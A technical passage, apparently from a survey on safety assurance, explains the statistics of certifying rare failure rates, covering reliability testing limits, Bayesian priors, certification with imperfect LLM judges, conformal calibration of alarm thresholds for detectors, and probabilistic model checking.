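1. A life-critical system may need a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours.
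2. The testers use only the record of successes and failures, and know nothing about the software's internal structure.
3. Every input has the same small chance of causing a failure.
4. Testing takes about as long as real operation, and the testers can afford only a few copies of the system.

The testers would therefore wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

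One way to try to avoid such a long test is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs and calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another way is to have three teams write separate programs that vote on each output. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming that the failures are independent enough would itself take an impossibly long test. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

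Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. They also point out that testers have to determine whether each answer was right, which makes testing a classifier slow. At a millisecond per image, a classifier could process three billion images in five weeks, but at ten seconds per label, one person working without a break would need about 950 years to label them. Testers would first have to collect three billion independent photographs of people in the path.

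Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates (the prior) and updates it with the test results. If an observer starts with almost no information and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is

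t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. To conclude that it will probably last a billion hours, an observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure or start with strong evidence that it was reliable.

They doubt that a developer's track record can supply that evidence. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a development method, and then sees it succeed in all n attempts, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

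### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior evidence without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor starts with confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Written for a miss rate b, the result after n violations without a miss is

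P(b ≤ p) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ], for p > ε.

Under the least favourable prior, a classifier that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that fails to meet it has a miss rate barely above p, where a test is least likely to reveal the failure.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more fatalities per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million, so the method can increase the testing required as well as reduce it.

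Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a detector's miss rate is at most 0.01% and wants 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%. The formula requires the detector to catch 830 violations in a row, compared with 2,995 under the classical calculation. If the two bounds are instead one in ten billion and one in a billion, the formula requires about 830 million rather than 3 billion. The saving is useful, but the test is still impractical. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no test, because the prior evidence already supports the claim. The reply therefore accepts Littlewood and Strigini's main point that very low failure rates require strong evidence from sources other than testing.

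Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing such evidence from simulations, the record of similar systems, and verification of simpler safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. But harmful text has no exact definition to verify a classifier against, so it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of one in ten billion. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even in established industries, expensive analyses that rate accidents as improbable enough often turn out to be wrong.

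The method also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure probability stays constant, so retraining the classifier generally means starting again or justifying a link between the old and new versions. With only these prior beliefs, no amount of testing can support a claim that the failure probability is below the goal ε.

A single miss can also reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no amount of error-free operation will then restore it. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper finds this when the assessor's prior concerns only the total error rate, misses and false alarms together. Such a prior allows for the possibility that good classifiers almost never miss, so one miss could be overwhelming evidence of a bad classifier. If the log records one error without its type, confidence can recover, but only because the assessor has less information. For confidence to recover after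 a known miss, the assessor has to justify a minimum probability for each type of error, even in a good classifier.

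## Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect judge

Suppose a developer wants to show that a chatbot gives harmful answers less than 5% of the time. People can label a few thousand answers, and a language model acting as a judge can label a hundred thousand more. The judge makes mistakes, so the developer uses the human labels to measure its error rates and accounts for those rates when interpreting its verdicts.

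### From a tolerated failure rate to a tolerated flagged rate

A judge with false-alarm rate a and miss rate b flags a share q = a + (1 − a − b)·v of outputs, where v is the true failure rate. If a + b is below 1, q rises with v, so a limit τ on the true failure rate becomes a limit on the flagged rate:

q_τ = a + (1 − a − b)·τ

Papers on language-model judges often write the tolerated flagged rate as FPR + (TPR − FPR)·τ, where FPR is the false-alarm rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is one minus the miss rate, and τ is the tolerated failure rate. If both error rates are 10% and τ is 5%, the tolerated flagged rate is 14%. The judge would flag 10% of a flawless chatbot's answers, which is only four percentage points below that limit.

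### The test

Feng and colleagues use this limit in a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the true failure rate is at least τ and certifies the system only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. It needs two random samples of the system's outputs, a small one labelled by people and a large one labelled by the judge.

Suppose people label 3,000 answers and find 90 harmful ones. The judge passes 9 of those 90 and flags 291 of the 2,910 acceptable answers, so both estimated error rates are 10%. It then labels another 100,000 answers. The test certifies the chatbot if the flagged share of these is below

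c = q_τ − 1.645·√( q_τ(1 − q_τ)/N + τ²·b(1 − b)/n₁ + (1 − τ)²·a(1 − a)/n₀ )

where N is the number of judged answers, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable answers in the human-labelled set. The factor 1.645 is for a 5% chance of certifying a system that fails at exactly the tolerated rate. The three terms under the root are the sampling variance of the flagged rate, of the estimated miss rate and of the estimated false-alarm rate.

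In this example, c is 13.1%. The false-alarm term accounts for 88% of the variance, because nearly all the answers are acceptable. Judging a million answers instead of 100,000 would therefore raise the threshold by less than 0.02 percentage points.

### When the judge helps

The developer could also base the test on the 3,000 human labels alone. That test certifies the chatbot if people find fewer than about 4.3% of answers harmful, and here they found 3%. If the true rate is 3%, the human-label test will almost certainly certify the chatbot, while the judge-based test does so only about 89% of the time.

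Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test is more likely to certify a good system. For large samples, it is

(1 − a − b)² > [ τ²·b(1 − b)/v + (1 − τ)²·a(1 − a)/(1 − v) ] / [ v(1 − v) ]

With the chatbot's numbers, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 3.1. If the miss rate stayed at 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 1.7% for the judge to help.

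Lee and colleagues find a similar limit for estimating a rate. If both of the judge's error rates are 10%, adding the judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are above about 14.6%, it never does. They measured seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Safety claims usually concern rare failures, and a judge has to be very accurate to improve estimates of those.

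Most of the loss comes from having to estimate the judge's error rates. If the developer knew them exactly, only the first variance term would remain and the threshold would rise from 13.1% to 13.8%. The chatbot could then pass with an estimated failure rate of almost 4.8%, instead of 3.8%. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap. They narrow it by restricting the estimated error rates to a range that the developer already believes contains the true rates, which helps most when there are fewer than 50 human labels. But if the true rates are outside that range, their test may certify bad systems too often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into a constrained estimate.

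### Experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers

Feng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs, a tolerated failure rate of 25% and a judge with a 5% miss rate. Using the judge clearly improved on human labels alone when its false-alarm rate was 5%, but was no better, and sometimes worse, when that rate was 50%.

They also used three public datasets: Jigsaw's online comments, the Hate Speech Offensive collection of tweets, and SafeRLHF, which contains safety labels for answers by the model Alpaca-7B. For the first two, they tested a small language model that classified the posts, and counted each wrong classification as a failure. Across 1,000 random trials per setting, the test kept false certifications to the intended 5%. It did much better than human labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually did even better.

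Two examples from the Hate Speech data show how much the test result depends on the human-labelled sample. The classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets. In the first example, the tolerated rate was 60%. The error rate in a sample of 25 human labels was 48%, but this estimate was too uncertain to certify the classifier. The judge-based test correctly certified it. In the second example, the tolerated rate was 30%, and the judge's false-alarm rate was estimated at 52.9% from a different 25 labels. That estimate raised the tolerated flagged rate to 67%. The judge flagged only 44.7% of tweets, so the test wrongly certified the classifier.

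The second result should have looked suspicious, because it implies a failure rate of about −17%. A developer who gets a negative estimate should collect more labels before certifying anything.

### Whether the 5% limit holds in small samples

Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample, but their theorem limits false certifications to 5% plus an unspecified remainder, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The threshold also relies on a normal approximation, which they say may be inaccurate for rare failures or for small calibration sets, for example those with fewer than five items.

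The approximation can fail with larger sets too. Suppose a system fails exactly 25% of the time, the tolerated rate is 25%, and the judge never raises a false alarm but misses 20% of failures. People label 40 outputs, of which 10 are failures. The judge catches all 10 with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The estimated miss rate and its variance term are then both zero, which amounts to assuming that the judge never misses. With 10,000 judged outputs, the threshold is 24.3%, and the judge flags about 20%, so the system passes. The chance of a false certificate is therefore about twice the stated 5%.

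The developer can avoid this with exact binomial bounds, which Feng and colleagues suggest as future work. One version takes a lower bound on the false-alarm rate, an upper bound on the miss rate and an upper bound on the flagged rate, each with at most a 1.67% chance of being wrong. For the chatbot, this lowers the threshold from 13.1% to about 12.2%.

### Intervals and prediction-powered inference

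Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the true rate instead of making a yes-or-no decision. It uses the same three sources of variance, divided by (1 − a − b)². They also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the judge's record on each class, so a perfect score on ten failures is no longer treated as certainty. In 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average, far too wide to check a 5% limit.

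Prediction-powered inference starts from the failure rate that people found and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human-labelled failure rate + λ × (flagged rate on the large set − flagged rate on the human-labelled set)

If the judge flags a larger share of the large set than of the human-labelled one, the human sample probably contained unusually few failures, so the estimate rises. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, which is near zero when the judge is useless. For the chatbot, the best λ is about 0.21, and the judge then adds as much precision as about 600 extra human labels would. Setting λ to 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

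Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the judge's error rates, but the human-labelled outputs must be a random sample of the outputs whose failure rate is being estimated. Suppose the 3,000 labels came from an older version of the chatbot and the new version fails 8% of the time, with the judge's error rates unchanged. The judge flags 16.4% of the new answers, so the new version correctly fails Feng and colleagues' test. PPI++ still relies mostly on the old human labels, so it estimates a failure rate of about 3.8% and would certify the new version.

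### Judges that abstain

A judge can also abstain when its uncertainty is high. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to judges that check factual answers. The judge gives a verdict if its uncertainty score is low enough. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if the score is still too high, it leaves the answer for a person. An exact binomial bound computed from a calibration set then limits the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

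The bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs and picks the one that accepts the most answers. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. With 500 possible thresholds at each stage (250,000 pairs), the stricter version needs about five times as many accepted verdicts in an error-free calibration set to support the same bound.

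A limit on the judge's wrong verdicts does not by itself limit the system's failure rate, because the outputs on which the judge abstains could all be failures. If the judge flags 1% of outputs, abstains on 10%, and is wrong on at most 2% of the verdicts it gives, the failure rate could be as high as 1% + 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 12.8%. Most of that comes from the abstentions, so the developer would need people to review at least a random sample of them.

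### When the judge's error rates change

Feng and colleagues' test assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both datasets. This is reasonable if both are random samples from the same system. But the 3,000 human labels were already enough to certify the chatbot, so the developer would save money mainly by reusing the judge's measured error rates on later versions, where the assumption may fail.

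Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 6% on the new version, while its miss rate stays at 10%. If the judge flags 13% of the new answers, the chatbot passes, since the threshold is 13.1%. But the true failure rate is (0.13 − 0.06)/0.84, or about 8.3%. The certificate is wrong because the judge has become more accurate while the test still assumes the old false-alarm rate, and so counts some real failures as false alarms. More human labels from the old version would make this worse by raising the threshold towards 14%.

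Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the general error. Writing a₀ and b₀ for the old error rates and a and b for the new ones, the estimated failure rate differs from the true one by

[ (1 − v)(a − a₀) + v(b₀ − b) ] / (1 − a₀ − b₀)

A developer can use this formula to find how much the judge's error rates can change before the certificate becomes invalid. With 13% flagged and a 10% miss rate, the true failure rate is within the 5% limit only if the false-alarm rate is at least 8.9%.

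Much larger changes occur in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges wrongly marked 12% to 16% of successes as failures in the shortest third of runs, and 52% to 82% in the longest third. An agent that takes longer routes to the same result could therefore look much worse, although Ameur and colleagues caution that length may not be the only cause. Smaller changes can also reverse a comparison between two systems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates that if a judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise good outputs from a new version, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of 0.25 points.

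Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found large changes in medicine. They tested two judges that look for facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. One judge lists the facts in the transcript and checks them one at a time, and the other does everything in a single prompt. They tested both first on a benchmark they had built, then on real notes from three commercial products.

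| | False alarms, benchmark | False alarms, real notes | Omissions caught, benchmark | Omissions caught, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact | 2.7% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 51.7% |
| Single prompt | 6.2% | 44.2% | 36.9% | 85.1% |

Real notes leave out more than the benchmark notes do, so the judges flagged more. Even if no real note had an omission, a hospital that corrected the flagged rate with the benchmark error rates would estimate that 90% of notes had one with the first judge and 124% with the second. Fox and colleagues treat the false-alarm rates on real notes as upper bounds, because the notes their reviewers cleared may still have had omissions. Using benchmark error rates on real notes would lead a hospital to reject good notes, but measuring the judge on messy notes and then applying it to tidier ones could lead it to accept bad notes.

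### Random human audits

One possible solution is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each type of output. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 types of agent run, defined by length, task and number of tool calls. Even with 4,800 labels, only about 80% of the new agent's runs belonged to types with enough examples, and the estimated success rate was off by 7.7 percentage points on average.

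Having people check a random 12% of the new agent's own runs gave an average error of about 2 points. The method predicts the outcome of every run from the judge's verdict and other features, then uses the human labels to correct the average prediction. It gives less weight to labels from runs that were more likely to be checked. Because the developer sets the checking probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor.

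Developers may also want to look at the results after each check and stop when they seem good enough. In 200 simulated audits with up to 3,000 runs each, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of audits. Ameur and colleagues' method, which allows for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee requires independently drawn tasks and an agent that doesn't change during the audit, so updating the agent means starting a new audit.

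## Setting the alarm threshold by conformal calibration

An engineer who fixes the threshold first must accept whatever miss rate they then measure. They can instead choose a target, such as missing at most 5% of violations, and look for a threshold that meets it. Conformal calibration finds such a threshold for any classifier that scores each case, even a bad classifier, and it needs only a set of known violations.

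### The algorithm

Suppose that a higher score means a likelier violation and that the target miss rate is α. The engineer fixes the classifier and then:

1. scores n violations from outside the training data,
2. sorts these scores from lowest to highest,
3. takes k as the whole part of α(n + 1), and
4. flags every new case that scores at or above the k-th lowest score, or simply every case if k = 0.

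With 99 violations and a target of 5%, k is 5. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, so the classifier misses the four calibration violations that scored below it.

The n + 1 can make the rule stricter than simply letting 5% of the calibration violations through. With 100 violations, the simpler rule would miss five, and the classifier would then miss a new violation with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. The algorithm sets k to 5 and misses four, which lowers the probability to 5/101, or 4.95%.

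### Why the bound holds

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, gives the proof in a few lines. Suppose a new violation arrives that is exchangeable with the 99 in the calibration set, and put its score among theirs to make 100. Every order of the 100 is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second-lowest, and so on up to the highest. The classifier misses the new violation only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration score, which means that it ranks among the lowest five of the 100. The probability of this is 5/100. In general, if no two scores are equal,

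P(pass | V) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Tied scores can only reduce the misses, because the classifier flags anything that equals the threshold.

The proof uses neither the classifier's accuracy nor any acceptable cases, so the guarantee still holds if violations become more or less common, as long as the distribution of the violations themselves stays the same.

If the target is below 1/(n + 1), k is 0 and the system flags everything. To avoid this, an engineer needs at least 19 violations for a target of 5%, 99 for 1%, 999 for 0.1%, and about a billion for one in a billion. A better algorithm would not help much if it still used only the ranking of the scores. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proves that any such warning system that guarantees a miss rate of α from n violations has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. With 99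 violations and a target of 0.1%, that is at least 90%.

### Fire and smoke

Sandireddy tried the algorithm on two public detectors of fire and smoke in camera images. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images containing fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. For a target miss rate of 5%, calibration typically set the thresholds at 0.28 and 0.42, and the detectors then missed 4.8% and 4.9% on average over 200 random splits of the data. False-alarm rates were between 1.2% and 3.0% across three ways of turning a detector's output into a single score.

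For a target of 1%, they rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. The detector found nothing in some of the images with fire or smoke and gave them a score of zero. Only a threshold of zero catches those images, and it sets off the alarm on every image.

The 5% target covers all violations together, so a detector can meet it and still miss some kinds much more often. When the overall miss rate was just under 5%, the detectors missed 8.2% and 8.6% of images with smoke but no fire, and less than 1% of images with both. This is a problem for an early-warning system because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. An engineer could calibrate on each kind of violation separately and use the lowest of the resulting thresholds, which would keep the miss rate for every kind within the target but cause more false alarms.

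If the groups are visible in the input, such as day and night, each can have its own threshold. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that this works for finitely many groups. Each group then needs its own 19 violations for a 5% target. The textbook also proves that the approach does not extend to individual inputs. When inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed a 5% miss rate for every input, without assumptions about the data, would have to flag every possible input at least 95% of the time.

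### Graded losses

Some misses are worse than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The engineer chooses the least cautious threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss on the i-th calibration case. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α, provided that the most cautious threshold would keep every case's loss within α.

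If every miss has a loss of 1, the formula allows four misses among 99 violations, since (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. If a severe miss has a loss of 1 and a mild one 0.1, it allows any mix of misses whose losses total at most 4, such as four severe misses or forty mild ones.

The extra B stands for the new case's unknown loss. Even if that loss is as large as possible, the average over all n + 1 cases is at most α. An engineer who could see all n + 1 losses would choose the least cautious threshold that keeps their average at or below α. This choice does not depend on which case is the new one, so the new case's expected loss equals the average. The real engineer's threshold is at least as cautious, so its expected loss cannot be higher.

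An engineer can also calibrate on a random sample of all cases, safe ones as well as violations, with a loss of 1 when the classifier passes a violation and 0 otherwise. This limits the joint miss probability used in the joint-miss bound. With 9,999 labelled cases and a target of 0.05%, the classifier can miss at most four violations.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a network that marks the pixels showing gut polyps in medical images. The loss was the share of polyp pixels that the network missed, and the target was an average loss of at most 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the images into 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, the average test loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The method met its target, but a doctor might want a different guarantee, because a network that missed one polyp in ten completely and marked the rest perfectly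 would also have an average loss of 10%.

The method can fail badly if the loss sometimes rises as the threshold becomes more cautious, as the residual violation rate can. Suppose the five unsafe actions that the earlier filter missed have the lowest scores. If the engineer lowers the threshold until only 990 safe actions pass instead of 8,910, those five still pass, and the residual rate rises from 0.056% to 0.5%.

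### The average and the calibration set in hand

The 5% in the example with 99 violations is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one. If that set contains few difficult violations, the fifth-lowest score is too high, and the classifier will miss more than 5% of violations for as long as it uses that threshold.

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the distribution of the realised miss rate. If the violations are independent draws and no scores are tied, it is a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, here Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when at most four of the 99 calibration violations come from the lowest-scoring 5% of all violations, so

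P(miss rate > 5%) = Σᵢ₌₀⁴ C(99, i) · 0.05ⁱ · 0.95⁹⁹⁻ⁱ ≈ 44.5%.

About one calibration set in twenty gives a miss rate above 9%. With 9,999 violations, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 percentage points, so the miss rate will be close to 5%, but the chance that it slightly exceeds 5% rises to nearly half.

The Beta distribution requires independent draws, while exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee. Suppose a drawer holds 100 photographs of violations and an engineer calibrates on 99 of them, drawn at random. The classifier will miss the remaining photograph with probability 5%, as guaranteed. But the 99 photographs determine which one is left, so given this calibration set, the probability of a miss is either 0% or 100%.

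Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will probably face very few dangerous situations, better than a company with a large fleet, which has to worry about many warnings failing together. Warnings might fail together partly because every car uses the same threshold. If the company calibrated on 19 violations for a 5% target, the chance of missing two new violations would be 0.48%, almost double the 0.25% if misses were independent.

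Luo and colleagues found little sign of this in driving data and describe the variance of the miss rate between random splits as very low. For a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, which seems large for that target. They had only about 50 unsafe examples to calibrate on, and the Beta distribution predicts a standard deviation of about 3.3 points from that sample size alone.

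### Adding a confidence level

A company that will use one threshold for years probably wants to know that this threshold is good, rather than that such thresholds are good on average. It can get this by choosing a smaller k. With 99 violations, the options are:

| k | Calibration violations missed | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.6% |
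| 2 | 1 | 2% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 3% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 4% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | 44.5% |

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set a limit δ on the last column and choose the largest k whose value in that column is at most δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 5% and k is 2. They call this the umbrella algorithm because it works with any classification method that produces scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*.

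The case k = 1, the zero-miss threshold described earlier, needs the fewest violations and requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, that means 59 violations, about three times the 19 that the average guarantee needs. Luo and colleagues suggest a much bigger gap, with the number of violations growing as 1/α² for a guarantee with a confidence level and only as 1/α for theirs, because they calculate the first figure from Hoeffding's inequality. That inequality would require about 600 violations here even if the classifier missed none of them, and using the exact binomial calculation instead removes most of the difference.

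Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, picked the threshold that missed at most 5% of the violations in the data. The true miss rate was at most 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm met the target in at least 95% of them.

Tong and colleagues also applied the algorithm to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss means failing to predict one. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations came before a mass killing. The algorithm holds back half of those 60 for calibration, and about 30 is far too few for a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. They suggest instead that a miss rate of up to 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if political scientists want a false-alarm rate of no more than 40%.

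Wrong labels affect the threshold too. If some of the calibration "violations" are actually acceptable cases with low scores, they lower the threshold and cause more false alarms. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a different rank, and proves that the true miss rate stays within the target with high probability. If labellers instead overlook violations that the classifier also scores low, the threshold will be too high.

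### Other losses and several thresholds

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) offer a version of the same idea for graded losses in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They compute an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at every threshold, then choose the least cautious threshold such that the bound is below the target there and at every more cautious threshold. For plain misses they recommend the exact binomial bound, which gives the same answer as the umbrella algorithm. With 99 violations, one miss gives an upper 95% bound of 4.7% and two misses give 6.2%, so a 5% target allows only one miss.

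Reusing the data to search through so many thresholds does not weaken the guarantee here, because the expected loss never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The engineer can end up with a threshold that is too lax only if the confidence bound is wrong at the point where the true loss equals the target, and the probability of that error is at most δ.

This argument fails when an engineer tunes several thresholds at once, as in the earlier example with ten lighting conditions, or when the loss can rise as well as fall. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles both problems by treating the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. The engineer lists the candidate settings, which might be combinations of ten thresholds, before looking at the calibration data. For each setting, the engineer tests the hypothesis that its loss is above the target, and keeps the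 setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Testing more settings makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, as with the twenty detectors tested on the same violations. The remedy there was to require more confidence from each test. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the general version, the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of N tests at δ/N instead of δ. The engineer therefore needs more violations to test more settings.

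Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem. The engineer orders the settings before seeing the data, usually starting with the most cautious, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can accept a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Afterwards the engineer may use any setting that passed, including the one that gave the fewest false alarms on the same data.

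*Learn then Test* also allows several requirements at once, such as a miss rate below 5% and a false-alarm rate below 10%. If the classifier cannot meet both, probably no setting will pass and the engineer will get no threshold.

### A valid guarantee for a useless alarm

Getting no threshold can be better than getting one that meets only a target for misses. Luo and colleagues, who were early users of conformal calibration for robot warning systems, showed in experiments how little such a target requires of the classifier. Their main example was a driver alert that predicts the paths of nearby vehicles and sounds if one is about to come too close. On a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the guaranteed limit and false alarms were well below 1%. They used one trajectory from each driving scene because trajectories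 from the same scene are correlated. An engineer who wants a guarantee about an entire drive can calibrate on whole runs instead of single moments.

In the second example, a robot picked up objects while a neural network predicted whether each grasp would succeed, and the system had to warn of grasps that would fail. With a target of 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful grasps. With a target of 10%, it missed 10% of the failures and the false alarms fell to 4%.

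Luo and colleagues then made the network's predictions worse by mixing in random noise. False alarms kept rising, but the miss rate stayed within its limit. When they replaced the predictions entirely with random numbers, the miss rate was still within the limit, and the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps. The algorithm should behave this way because a random score can't separate failures from successes, so it has to flag 95% of all grasps to catch 95% of the failures.

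Such a system would be useless as a filter. By the earlier odds formula, the random score multiplies the odds of a failure by 0.05/0.05, or 1, so the grasps it passes are as likely to fail as the ones it received. For the real network the factor is 0.05/0.89, which reduces the odds about 18-fold. Yet both systems are guaranteed to miss at most 5% of failures. A safety claim about what passes a filter therefore also needs the false-alarm rate, which conformal calibration on violations does not provide.

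### Limiting false alarms instead

An engineer can also use the algorithm to calibrate on acceptable cases, flagging only new cases that score above nearly all of them. This guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate but not on the miss rate.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used conformal calibration to set the alarm threshold for language models that screen emails for phishing and spam. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target of 1% false alarms, and compared the result with a threshold tuned in the usual way on a validation set.

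| Classifier | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Misses, tuned | Misses, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

All three classifiers met the false-alarm target with conformal calibration, but calibration doubled Claude's miss rate and almost quadrupled GPT-4o's. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this job at a 1% target.

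GPT-4o did so badly partly because it gave only 10 different scores across the whole collection, while BERT gave 1,176. When hundreds of emails share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none. The next threshold down would have raised the false-alarm rate above 1%, so the algorithm used one with a rate of 0.1%, which missed far more. Averaging three randomised runs of GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and reduced its miss rate to 26.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Tied scores can also be a problem when the target limits misses. If a tenth of all violations share the lowest possible score, a system with a 5% miss target will usually have to flag everything.

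One threshold cannot in general meet the targets for both false alarms and missed violations, but a system can use two. ConformalGuard clears the least suspicious emails automatically, sends others to an analyst and blocks only the most suspicious without review. All of its limits concern legitimate emails. A developer who also had a calibration set of violations could limit misses by using it to set the threshold below which the system clears emails automatically. A poor classifier would then leave many emails for people to check instead of missing more violations.

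Bista and colleagues stress that any change to the model or its prompt requires a new calibration, because the old scores don't describe the new classifier. The false-alarm rate can also exceed its target when the emails change. When they calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on a different public collection, the rate was 2.1%, twice the target. Weighted versions of the algorithm can correct for some of these changes if the engineer can estimate how the mix of inputs has changed.

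## Putting a confusion matrix inside a probabilistic model

A robot that acts on a classifier's outputs affects the classifier's next input. If a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the car moves closer before taking another picture, and by then it may no longer have room to stop. The chance of a collision depends on the detector's errors, how the controller responds to each output, and how quickly the car can slow down.

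A model checker can combine all three, but it can't handle an exact model of the camera and the network. The network may have millions of parameters, and nobody has a formula that describes every image a street can produce. Engineers can instead measure how often the camera and network together produce each verdict in each true state, and give the model checker the resulting table of probabilities.

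### From counts to a Markov chain

The table starts as a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each predicted class. Getting from these counts to a probability of system failure takes six steps:

1. Divide the possible true states into a finite number of classes, such as "obstacle" and "no obstacle".
2. Run the network on labelled images from every class and count its verdicts.
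3. Divide each count by the total for its true class, which gives the probability of each verdict in that class.
4. Combine these probabilities with the controller, which chooses an action for each verdict, and the dynamics, which determine the next state.
5. Write the failure as a temporal-logic property, such as "the system eventually reaches a collision".
6. Use a model checker to compute the probability of that property.

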